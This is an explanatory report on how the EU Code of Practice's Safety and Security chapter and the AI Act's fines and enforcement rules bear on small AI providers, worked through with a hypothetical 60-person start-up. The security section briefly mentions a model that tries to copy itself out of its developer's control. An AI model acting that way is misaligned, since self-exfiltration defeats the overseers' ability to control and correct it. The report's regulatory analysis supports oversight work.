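Small signatories may contact the AI Office about external evaluators, and the Office "may provide support or resources". This provision appears in Appendix 3.5, which covers tests before release, and in Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release.

Before release, both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, secure ways of handling information, and no financial dependence on the company. The company must give them enough access, information, computing power and time. According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and testing methods.

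After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. It must also give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can see what the model could do if someone removed its protections. A small team has to publish selection criteria, choose among applicants, pay for the computing and keep the less protected version secure while outsiders use it.

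Help from the AI Office could therefore be valuable, but the clauses guarantee very little. A company of any size can write to the AI Office, which is free to refuse. If it refuses, the small company still has to meet the same duties. The chapter does not specify what "support or resources" might include. The phrase could cover computing time, an introduction to qualified evaluators, or a short email with advice.

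A signatory of any size can go ahead without outside evaluators if it has looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception might help a start-up if the few good evaluators were busy with larger clients. A start-up that had found a qualified evaluator but didn't want to pay the fee would have difficulty using it, because the exception is for companies that cannot find anyone suitable.

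### What the chapter does not relax

Small signatories must do the following on the same terms as large ones:

- write a state-of-the-art Framework and reassess it at least every 12 months
- develop scenarios for each systemic risk, including the four compulsory ones
- run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour
- decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin
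- build safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them
- protect the model against defined attackers
- have outside evaluators test the model
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days.

The rules on evaluations are demanding for a small team. Testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Software engineering skill alone, for example, is not enough to judge whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. As evidence of expertise, the chapter suggests a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. The tests must bring out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, and other researchers must be able to reproduce the results.

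To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company normally defines tiers of capability in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then adds a margin for weaknesses in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. Suppose the 60-person company sets a tier for models that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and it cannot rule out from its tests that its only model has reached this tier. If it cannot show that safeguards keep the risk acceptable, it has to stop the release and fix the problem. The chapter does not allow the company to weigh the chance of running out of money during the delay against that risk.

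The security rules require a company to plan for an attack by a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. The group has its own equipment for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. The company must also plan for insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. A start-up has to withstand the same attackers as Google, although it might have fewer than ten security staff.

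Any signatory can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example to suit how it is organised. A start-up could use this flexibility to rely on a cloud provider's controls instead of building its own. But signatories without enough in-house security expertise need regular independent external reviews, a requirement that will probably affect small companies more often. The chapter also exempts some less capable models from its security rules, regardless of which company provides them.

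The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

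The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The chapter uses business days elsewhere but plain "days" here, so weekends presumably count. If the 60-person company learns on a Friday evening that its model helped to shut down a power grid, its report is due on Sunday, so it needs someone on call who can write the report.

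The initial report covers what happened, the harm, the model's involvement and the company's response, but the analysis of causes can follow later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The amount of detail depends on the incident's severity. Signatories can miss a deadline in "exceptional circumstances", but a permanently small staff probably wouldn't count.

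### The definition of "appropriate"

Many duties in the chapter require something to be "appropriate", such as safety mitigations or a safety margin. A small company might argue that a €20,000 test is appropriate for a start-up, even if Google would need a €2 million one.

The glossary's definition of "appropriate" makes this argument very difficult. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and it can draw on best practice, the state of the art or something newer. The definition does not mention cost or company size. If only the €2 million test could show whether the model was dangerous, no other test would be appropriate.

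"Suitable and necessary" are also the first two parts of the general proportionality test in EU law. The glossary omits the third part, which compares a measure's burden with its benefit and is where a company's limited money and staff would normally count. The general principle still binds the AI Office, so a small company could object that a particular demand was excessive. It would have to base that objection on EU law, because the Code's definition of "appropriate" does not support it.

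The definition protects companies from unnecessary work. If a simple automated test conclusively shows that a model cannot help with a cyberattack, the company does not need an expensive trial with human experts to rule out that risk. Large companies benefit equally, because the exemption depends on the model's test results.

The chapter also uses the word "adequate", which the glossary does not define, and this gives small providers slightly more flexibility. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators access to its model, and a start-up might argue that it needs fewer than Google. But under recital (i), signatories must interpret every commitment and measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so the start-up would need more than two evaluators if two could not cover the main risks.

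### How the clauses on size changed

The independent experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final version. According to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, simpler compliance for SMEs was already one of the aims of the first draft, published in November 2024.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, had much more specific relief. It used performance indicators with numerical targets, and set several of them at zero for SMEs:

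| Indicator in the December 2024 draft | Target for larger companies | Target for SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations that other researchers could easily run on other models | 25% | 0% |
| Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% | 0% |
| Number of parties with whom the company shared guidance on good practice | 10 | 0 |
| Number of new evaluation tools shared with at least five others | 3 | 0 |

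Most of these targets concerned help for other developers and researchers. The draft did not lower the targets for testing a company's own model in the same way. For example, 80% of evaluations for the highest level of risk had to be state of the art, whatever the company's size. SMEs could concentrate on existing tests, including open-source ones, while larger companies also had to try to improve on them.

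Exploratory research was a partial exception, because it could reveal unknown dangers in the company's own model. The draft still expected SMEs to do some exploratory work, at a level appropriate to their size, despite the target of zero hours. The final chapter requires open-ended testing from every signatory, regardless of size.

In the December draft's recital on size, simplified compliance for SMEs "will be provided where appropriate", which is firmer than "should be possible" in the final version. But under the same draft recital, a provider's lack of expertise was also a reason for more detailed risk assessment. A small, inexperienced company could therefore have had a claim to simplified compliance while also needing to assess its risks in more detail.

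The March 2025 draft, by Peukert, Castets-Renard and the other chairs, dropped the indicators. The chairs explained that companies could have manipulated many of them. They replaced some of the zero targets with duties for larger companies to share tools and good practice, and for SMEs to make their best efforts to use them. In the final chapter, a recital merely recognises the advantages of sharing. Small companies therefore lost a possible source of free testing methods.

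The March draft required evaluations to meet the standards of a major machine-learning conference or a leading scientific journal. An SME that lacked the money or expertise for this could notify the AI Office and agree on "a suitable alternative means" of complying. The final chapter omits both this standard and the SME option, but still requires evaluations to be accurate, realistic and reproducible.

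The rules on management roles changed less. The December draft already let SMEs put one executive in charge of risk management, while a larger company needed a chief risk officer with a team. Under the same draft, part of an SME's board would take responsibility, while a larger company would have an internal audit function. The final chapter keeps these differences in substance.

The concession on Model Reports came later. The December draft based the amount of detail on the model's level of risk and required enough for the AI Office to assess the company's methods. It had no general reduction for small companies. The final Commitment 7 adds one, although recital (c) still ties the level of detail to the model's risk. The two provisions can conflict when a small company reports on a dangerous model, because its size calls for less detail and the risk calls for more.

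The drafters also added SMCs late. The principle on company size that Peukert, Castets-Renard and their colleagues published in March 2025 covers only SMEs and start-ups, but the final text of July includes SMCs throughout. The Commission adopted its definition of an SMC on 21 May 2025, which probably explains the change. As a result, companies with up to 749 staff could qualify for relief that the drafters had designed for companies with fewer than 250.

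### ACT's complaint

ACT | The App Association criticised the March draft for recognising small companies' limited resources in its opening principles but making little allowance for them in its detailed rules. It argued that small developers would in effect have to meet the same standards as the largest ones, with only general references to flexibility.

ACT says it represents small technology companies, particularly app developers. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of ACT's funding came from Apple, so its views may not come from small companies alone. ACT also does not mention in its criticism that many of its members are downstream providers with no duties under this chapter.

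Its main example was the measure that let SMEs negotiate an alternative to the standards of leading journals. Many small companies have no lawyers or compliance staff to handle such negotiations, and the draft gave no examples of acceptable alternatives. Decisions by the AI Office, which was not yet fully operational, would have varied from case to case. ACT asked for requirements graded by company size, templates and checklists, and fixed timelines for dealing with the AI Office.

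The final chapter addresses only part of ACT's complaint about unpredictability. It removed the journal standard and the negotiations that went with it, and its rules on management roles are concrete enough for a small company to follow without asking anyone. But it has no simplified template for a Model Report, no examples of how much detail a small company may leave out, and no deadline for the AI Office to answer a request for help. The complaint therefore still applies to Commitment 7 and recital (h).

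Its complaint about equal standards is weaker. A company that offers a systemic-risk model has to find out whether the model is dangerous, and a checklist for small businesses would not make the necessary tests easier. Templates could still save the company time when it writes its report after the tests.

### The 60-person company and a large competitor

The table compares the 60-person company with a large competitor. Both have signed the chapter, and each has a systemic-risk model that does not qualify for the lighter treatment given to "similarly safe or safer" models.

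| Duty | 60-person company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | State of the art, reassessed at least every 12 months | Same |
| Evaluations by its own testers | State of the art, with qualified testers | Same |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required, but it can ask the AI Office for help | Required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required, but it can ask the AI Office for help | Required |
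| Decision on whether risks are acceptable | Tiers set in advance, with a safety margin | Same |
| Safety mitigations | Able to withstand deliberate attacks | Same |
| Security | Protection against insiders and a skilled group with up to €1 million | Same |
| Model Report | Every heading, with less detail if size and capacity make this necessary | Every heading in full |
| Oversight of risk management | One board member can take the main responsibility | Board committee or another independent body |
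| Executive who monitors risk | Can also run research or product development | Cannot run research or product development |
| Check on whether the system works | Periodic review by the board | Internal audit or equivalent, with outside auditors where appropriate |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Same |
| Detailed records for the AI Office | Kept for at least ten years after release | Same |

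## Matching assessment effort to the model's risk and the provider's capacity

A provider of any size has less to do under the Safety and Security chapter if its model poses less risk. This could help the 60-person company more than the concessions for SMEs and SMCs, because it can remove the need for outside testing or for the chapter's security measures. But the company has to show that its model qualifies, which is difficult when it has only one model.

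### Testing in proportion to risk

Two recitals in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter set the general approach. Under recital (c), scrutiny should be proportionate to the systemic risk at each point in the model's life, especially in how detailed documents and reports are. A company does not need to repeat an assessment that still fits the model's risks. Under recital (a), appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, unless the company can "conclusively" rule out the risk with something less advanced. If a less advanced test gives an ambiguous result, the company therefore has reason to test more.

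The chapter also allows "lighter-touch" evaluations during a model's development, which need not meet the standards for full evaluations. Companies choose in advance what will trigger these evaluations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests testing whenever effective training compute doubles and before giving the model new tools. Companies must still complete the full assessment before release.

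### The test for similarly safe or safer models

The chapter's main risk-based concession is for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". A company applies the test separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

The company first needs a reference model that meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
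- The company has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The company has no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Under the first condition, an older model can serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code.

The company then checks whether its new model creates any materially different way for harm to occur. For example, a model that can operate laboratory equipment might create one even if it has no more biological knowledge than the reference model.

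Next come the benchmark scores. The company runs light-weight but state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to the risk. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard a minor increase in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. Here is how the rule would work with some invented scores:

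| Model | General benchmark | Cyber benchmark | Can it qualify for cyber risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 40% | |
| Smaller, cheaper model | 64% | 37% | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| Specialised coding model | 66% | 52% | No |
| Improved successor | 78% | 55% | No |

The successor would probably fail for the other risks too, because the general benchmark counts for each of them.

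Finally, the company checks whether any other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, could materially increase the risk. It has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

The margin matters because benchmarks run with a small token budget can hide differences between models. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how long cyber tasks could be, in human working time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the testers raised its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. A new model could therefore tie with an old reference model on a low-budget benchmark but be well ahead of it when a determined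 attacker pays for more computing.

### Which duties fall away

| Duty | Effect of passing the test |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required for that risk |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Not required if the model passes for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Not required |
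| Published summary of the Framework | Not required if all the company's models pass |

The company must still identify risks, maintain safeguards, report serious incidents and submit a Model Report explaining why both the reference model and the new model meet the conditions. It must also update the report if something undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

It is less clear how far the company can cut its own testing. METR's template assumes that the company can switch to lighter evaluations which confirm that the model stays within known limits. Recital (c) and the chapter's passage on "reduced parts" of the assessment support this. But the measure that requires state-of-the-art evaluations contains no exception for these models, and the benchmarks used for the comparison have to comply with it. A cautious company would agree its reduced testing plan with the AI Office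 before relying on it.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because a serious incident shows that it was never safe, the company has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped.

### Using another company's model as the reference

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, illustrated the concession with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it spends most of its effort on Opus and has little left to do for the smaller models.

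The 60-person company has no equivalent of Opus to use as a reference for its first model. Its second model will probably be better than the first, so the first is unlikely to work as a reference for it. The concession would help if the company later released a smaller version of one of its models. Until then, it needs another provider's model as a reference.

The chapter permits this, but the visibility condition is a serious obstacle. A company is presumed to have enough visibility if it developed the reference model itself, or if it has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment, including the model's weights. Google is unlikely to give a competitor Gemini's weights, but a developer that had invested in the start-up might share its own model's weights under a contract.

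A model with freely downloadable weights is a more realistic choice. The start-up can run any test it likes on such a model, but it may know little about the training data or how the developer built in the safeguards. It could still argue that it knows enough, because the presumption isn't the only way to meet the condition. But it would need a wider safety margin to allow for what it doesn't know. If the two models' scores were close, the wider margin could make the new model fail.

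The start-up would also have to find a model of the right age. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, needs no assessment under the Code, but a good new model would probably outscore it. A downloadable model released after 10 July 2025 might be capable enough, but its developer must have completed the Code's assessment and sent the AI Office a Model Report. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so its newer models might not qualify.

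A start-up that relies on another company's model also depends on events it can't control. If researchers discovered that the reference model could help someone make a pathogen, the start-up might have to arrange a full outside evaluation within six months, even though its own model had not changed.

### The exemption from security duties

The chapter's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with freely downloadable weights. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model when a better one is free.

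This exemption is much easier for a small company to use. The company only has to compare its model's capabilities with the other model's, which it can download and test, so it needs no information about how the other developer trained that model. The other developer need not have signed the Code or assessed anything. As downloadable models improve, the exemption will cover more companies behind the frontier, including many small providers.

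The chapter does not explain how to compare two models that are good at different things. Suppose a start-up's model is worse than a downloadable one at almost everything but better at virology. Someone who wanted to make a virus would have a good reason to steal it. The chapter aims to reduce systemic risk, so the start-up should protect the model.

A model can qualify for one concession but not the other. For instance, Llama 3.1-405B might be too poorly documented to serve as a reference model but strong enough to exempt a weaker model from the security measures. The weaker model would still need outside evaluation. The exemption also exists only in the Code, so a signatory that uses it is relying on the Code's interpretation of adequate cybersecurity under Article 55.

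### Choosing a proportionate evaluation

In a February 2026 article in *Science*, Mougan and colleagues tried to determine how much testing is enough for a model that earns no exemption. The article followed a series of workshops organised by the AI Office. Nine of the 22 authors work there, so the article is a useful sign of how the Office's staff think, although it does not bind the Commission.

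The article applies the three-part proportionality test to model evaluations. A suitable evaluation gives at least a minimum amount of useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the risk under assessment, and consistent with the principles of measurement science. It should also be sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, which rules out a test that every model passes or every model fails.

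A regulator judges whether an evaluation is necessary by comparing its burden with that of other, equally informative evaluations. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the evaluation and how far it intrudes on the provider's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupting its service.

The remaining options form what economists call a Pareto frontier: the evaluations for which no other gives at least as much information for less burden. An invented example shows how this works, with information scored from 0 to 10 and a minimum of 3:

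| Evaluation | Cost | Information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500 | 1 | Unsuitable |
| B | €5,000 | 4 | On the frontier |
| C | €30,000 | 4 | Unnecessary, because B is as informative and cheaper |
| D | €50,000 | 7 | On the frontier |
| E | €400,000 | 8 | On the frontier |

The regulator chooses between options B, D and E by weighing how dangerous the model seems, how certain that estimate is, and how heavy the burden would be for this provider. Real evaluations are harder to rank than these options, because one may be more realistic and another more precise. Mougan and colleagues accept that the final choice requires a value judgement.

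They suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Recital (a) takes the same approach, and AISI's results show its main weakness. In AISI's cyber tests, models solved about 8% of tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. A model that fails a screening test may have run out of budget, so the test has to save resources in some way other than a small token budget, such as by using easier tasks.

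### HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym

The article works through the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing evaluations.

HonestCyberEval shows the model the relevant code, including the lines where the testers have planted a flaw. The test is simple to run and needs few resources. A model's failure is informative because the task is easy, but success is only weak evidence of danger, since real attackers have to find the flaw first.

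BountyBench is closer to the work of a security expert and covers more stages of an attack, so testers can see where a model gets stuck. It takes more effort because testers have to set up and coordinate several systems.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects, compared with 40 tasks in BountyBench. The model usually gets a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code. It has to write an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one.

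Mougan and colleagues conclude that HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym all belong on the frontier, because each provides a level of information that neither of the others provides for less. A regulator might therefore ask for HonestCyberEval first, and for BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

CyberGym's large number of tasks makes its results more precise. If a model solves 20% of a random sample of tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 40 tasks, 6 points with 200 and 2 points with 1,507. Going from 200 tasks to 1,507 therefore takes more than seven times as many tasks to narrow the margin by only 4 points. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that the developers of a cybersecurity model chose 200 representative CyberGym tasks for routine testing, which reduced the work by 86.7%. A smaller version of the test is less precise but takes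 less work, and it may be all that a company needs to find out whether its model is far below a danger level.

The article overstates CyberGym's realism when it describes the benchmark as a highly realistic test of discovering and exploiting flaws. The standard version gives the model a description of the flaw, though a harder setting omits it, and causing a crash is not the same as taking over a computer. CyberGym also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so a company's model could score badly on it and still be good at other kinds of attack.

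### What evaluations and outside testing cost

Mougan and colleagues give no prices, but other sources do. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects cost figures for many public benchmarks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough estimates for outside audits but describes them as very uncertain.

| Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| CyberGym's original study, with 11 models | Over $40,000 in API fees and 1,000 chip-hours |
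| One run of PaperBench, in which a model replicates 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, once each | $40,000 |
| The same with eight runs each | $320,000 |
| Outside audit lasting a few weeks to a few months, relying heavily on what the company tells the auditors | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Outside audit lasting several months, based mainly on direct evidence | $1 million or more |
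| Continuous audit with deep technical access | Several million dollars a year |

The audits cover company practices as well as the model, so they go beyond the outside evaluations in the Code. Their cheapest level is probably closest to what the Code requires. Outside testers often have too little access and time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). Because the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access means, their paper, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposes three levels, from sending the model questions to examining its weights. Deeper access would presumably cost more, since the company has to supervise and secure it.

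Some costs are much the same whatever the model, which makes them a greater burden for small companies. A company has to write risk scenarios, build or adapt tests, hire people who understand pathogens or hacking, and find outside evaluators. Public benchmarks reduce the cost of developing tests but not of interpreting them. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that compliance would take five full-time staff three months for each model. That estimate predates the Code and concerned the European Parliament's proposed duties, so it is only a rough guide. Five people are 8% of the staff at a company of 60 and 0.1% at a company of 5,000.

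Other costs grow with the model, partly because larger models cost more to run. In the *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), the same 500 tasks cost $12.50 with GLM-5.2 and $141 with GPT-5.5, and would have cost over $600 with Claude Opus 4.8. These are customer prices, and a provider that tests its own model pays only for the computing.

More capable models also need longer tests, which are unnecessary for a weak model because it fails the shorter ones. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a billion-token attempt would cost $5,000, and twenty such tasks with five attempts each would cost $500,000.

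Repeating tests multiplies their cost, but it is hard to avoid because a model that fails once may succeed on the fifth attempt. According to Hugging Face, companies can shorten question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 without changing how models rank, but agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The software around the model also affects cost, and one study found a 33-fold difference between agent set-ups on identical tasks. If a cheaper set-up brings out just as much of the model's ability, the more expensive one is unnecessary in Mougan and colleagues' sense.

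Time is harder to save. Running the 500-task benchmark took about five hours with GPT-5.5, but the Code's 20 business days also have to cover designing the tests, fixing errors and studying the results.

### What provider capacity means for a well-funded start-up

Mougan and colleagues argue that a regulator should judge burden relative to the provider's size and capacity, how the provider releases the model, and how far its constraints are "self-inflicted". These factors apply only at the balancing stage. In the invented example, a small company could argue for B instead of D, but never for A, which tells the regulator too little to be suitable. The company's argument weakens as the risk increases, because the article gives considerable weight to testing until there is adequate confidence in the result.

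A rough budget for the 60-person company might include $800,000 for ten agent benchmarks, each run eight times at $10,000 a run. An outside audit could add $1 million. Five staff for three months would cost $500,000 if each costs the company $400,000 a year. The total is $2.3 million, excluding security and trials with human participants. That is about a sixth of the $14 million in computing needed to reach the systemic-risk threshold, but only about 0.15% of the company's €1.5 billion.

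Cost therefore doesn't justify giving this company a less informative test. Its small staff is a better reason for relief, but only in forms that keep the evaluation just as informative, such as accepting written answers instead of holding long meetings.

The staff shortage is also largely self-inflicted. The company knew before training began that the model would cross the threshold, and it could have hired evaluators along with researchers. A launch date that leaves ten days for testing is self-inflicted too. Mougan and colleagues don't define "self-inflicted", and the term could be applied too broadly, because every company chooses its headcount to some extent. A sensible limit would be to disregard only constraints that a provider could have foreseen and avoided at reasonable cost.

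A poorer company has a stronger claim, though not always a good one. If another start-up raised €20 million and spent most of it on computing, the $2.3 million budget would be a heavy burden. But the company would have created much of the problem itself by paying for a systemic-risk model without keeping enough money to test it.

A provider's capacity should matter most when its duties are unexpected, as they might be if the Commission designated a small company's model that was well below the compute threshold. The AI Office could then reasonably let the company run the cheapest suitable tests first and spread the rest over several months, provided the early results showed no sign of serious danger.

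## Fines, enforcement and official support for small providers

Article 99 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems, sets lower maximum fines for SMEs and, in most cases, SMCs. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has no such reduction, and its ceiling is never below €15 million, however small the company is.

### Article 99: fines for AI systems

Article 99 defines each ceiling with two amounts, a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. The company's size determines which applies.

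| Breach | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | SME | SMC | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation | €35 million | 7% | Lower of the two | Higher | Higher |
| Most other duties | €15 million | 3% | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% | Lower | Lower | Higher |

SMEs have had the lower ceiling since 2024. Article 99(6a), added by the 2026 amendment, extends it to SMCs, except for prohibited practices. An SME with a turnover of €50 million therefore risks at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice, while an SMC with a turnover of €60 million risks €35 million.

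National authorities impose most of these fines. Under Article 99(7), they should consider the company's size, turnover and market share when setting the amount. Member states must also consider the economic viability of SMEs and SMCs.

### Article 101: fines for model providers

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment did not change this. The EU's official text amends no article between 99 and 111, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no changes to Article 101.

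The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested.

An SME with an annual turnover of €20 million can be fined up to €600,000, or 3% of its turnover, for most breaches under Article 99. Under Article 101, it can be fined up to €15 million, which is 25 times as much and three quarters of its turnover.

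The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million for providers with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than €15 million. Almost all SMEs and SMCs are in this group.

| Turnover | Category in this example | Ceiling under Article 99(4) | Ceiling under Article 101 | Article 101 ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | SME | €0 | €15 million | – |
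| €20 million | SME | €0.6 million | €15 million | 75% |
| €50 million | SME | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €150 million | SMC | €4.5 million | €15 million | 10% |
| €500 million | Large | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | Large | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |

A small provider could easily miss the figure that matters to it, because *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an answer on the European Commission's help-desk website, mentions only fines of "up to 3% of global annual turnover", the limit that applies to a large company such as Google.

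The first row of the table shows the 60-person company with €1.5 billion in cash and no sales. Read literally, Article 99 caps its fine at a percentage of its sales, which is zero, so authorities would have to rely on other measures, such as ordering it to withdraw the product. Under Article 101, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, which is 1% of its cash. That fixed sum is harsh on a company with modest sales and little money, but without it the Commission could not fine the company with €1.5 billion at all.

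Incentives are another argument against applying the lower ceiling to model providers. Testing a systemic-risk model would cost roughly $2.3 million, based on the budget in the previous section. Under the lower ceiling, the largest possible fine for the SME with €20 million in sales would be less than the cost of the tests. This argument is much weaker for a small provider whose model has no systemic risk and whose only offence is an incomplete copyright policy, but Article 101 sets the same ceiling for both providers.

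### How proportionality limits the actual fine

The €15 million is a maximum. When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and take due account of proportionality. A fine of three quarters of a company's turnover for sending a document two weeks late would almost certainly be disproportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

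Unlike Article 99(7), Article 101 does not list the provider's size as a factor in setting fines. A small provider can still raise its size under the general principle of proportionality, but the text gives that argument less support. The fine must also be dissuasive, which would count against leniency for a company with few staff but a lot of cash.

Signing the Code may help too, because the Commission must take account of commitments made under a code of practice when it sets a fine. It would presumably count them in the provider's favour if the provider had made a serious effort to keep them. This applies to providers of any size.

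### When one company faces both regimes

Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Exceptions include products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure, and systems that police or border authorities provide. When the AI Office fines a company over a system it supervises, Article 75c applies the ceilings in Article 99, including the lower ones for SMEs and SMCs.

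Suppose the SME with €20 million in turnover trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it:

| What the company does | Article | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Does not tell users that the chatbot is an AI | 99(4) | €600,000 |
| Misleads the AI Office about the chatbot | 99(5) | €200,000 |
| Misleads the AI Office about the model | 101 | €15 million |
| Has no technical documentation for the model | 101 | €15 million |

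The maximum fine for giving the same office a false answer is therefore 75 times higher if the question was about the model. If the company had built the chatbot on someone else's model, a national authority would normally supervise it and Article 101 would not apply.

The lower ceilings don't limit every cost of a breach. For AI systems, the AI Office can reclaim the full cost of its supervision and enforcement work on a breach, including staff time, and Article 75a has no reduction for small companies. The Office can also impose daily penalties until a company complies. On the most natural reading, the limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2,700 a day for this SME.

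### Powers over model providers since August 2026

Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a French start-up deals with the AI Office about its model rather than with French authorities. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that legislators designed to escalate.

The AI Office starts by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with Article 53, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

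A recall could be worse than any fine for a start-up with one model, because the start-up might lose all its income, while a large company could sell something else. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that recalls were for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to fix the problem. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and can close the matter.

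### The procedural rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work. None of its provisions mentions SMEs, SMCs or provider size.

An evaluation can be demanding for a small team. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also set minimum speeds for the model's responses, and meeting them takes computing power that a start-up may need for its customers. The access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so a small provider can object to a request that goes further.

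In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence, at first sight, points to an infringement.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The Code considers 20 business days, or four weeks, suitable for most outside evaluations, so a start-up that wanted to answer with a new independent test would probably need an extension. It can request one before the deadline, with reasons, and having a very small staff seems a reasonable justification. The Commission will also consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

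The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. This helps small companies a little, since competitors with large legal departments face the same limit.

Access to the Commission's file is more expensive. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the complete file, so a start-up cannot rely on its in-house lawyer to review it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) describes similar restrictions in the draft rules for AI systems.

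The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Every request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A start-up may be much larger by then. EU competition law usually bases the maximum fine on turnover in the year before the decision. If the Commission follows the same approach here, a company with sales of €20 million when it broke the rules and €1 billion in the year before the decision would face a maximum fine of €30 million.

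### The first four months

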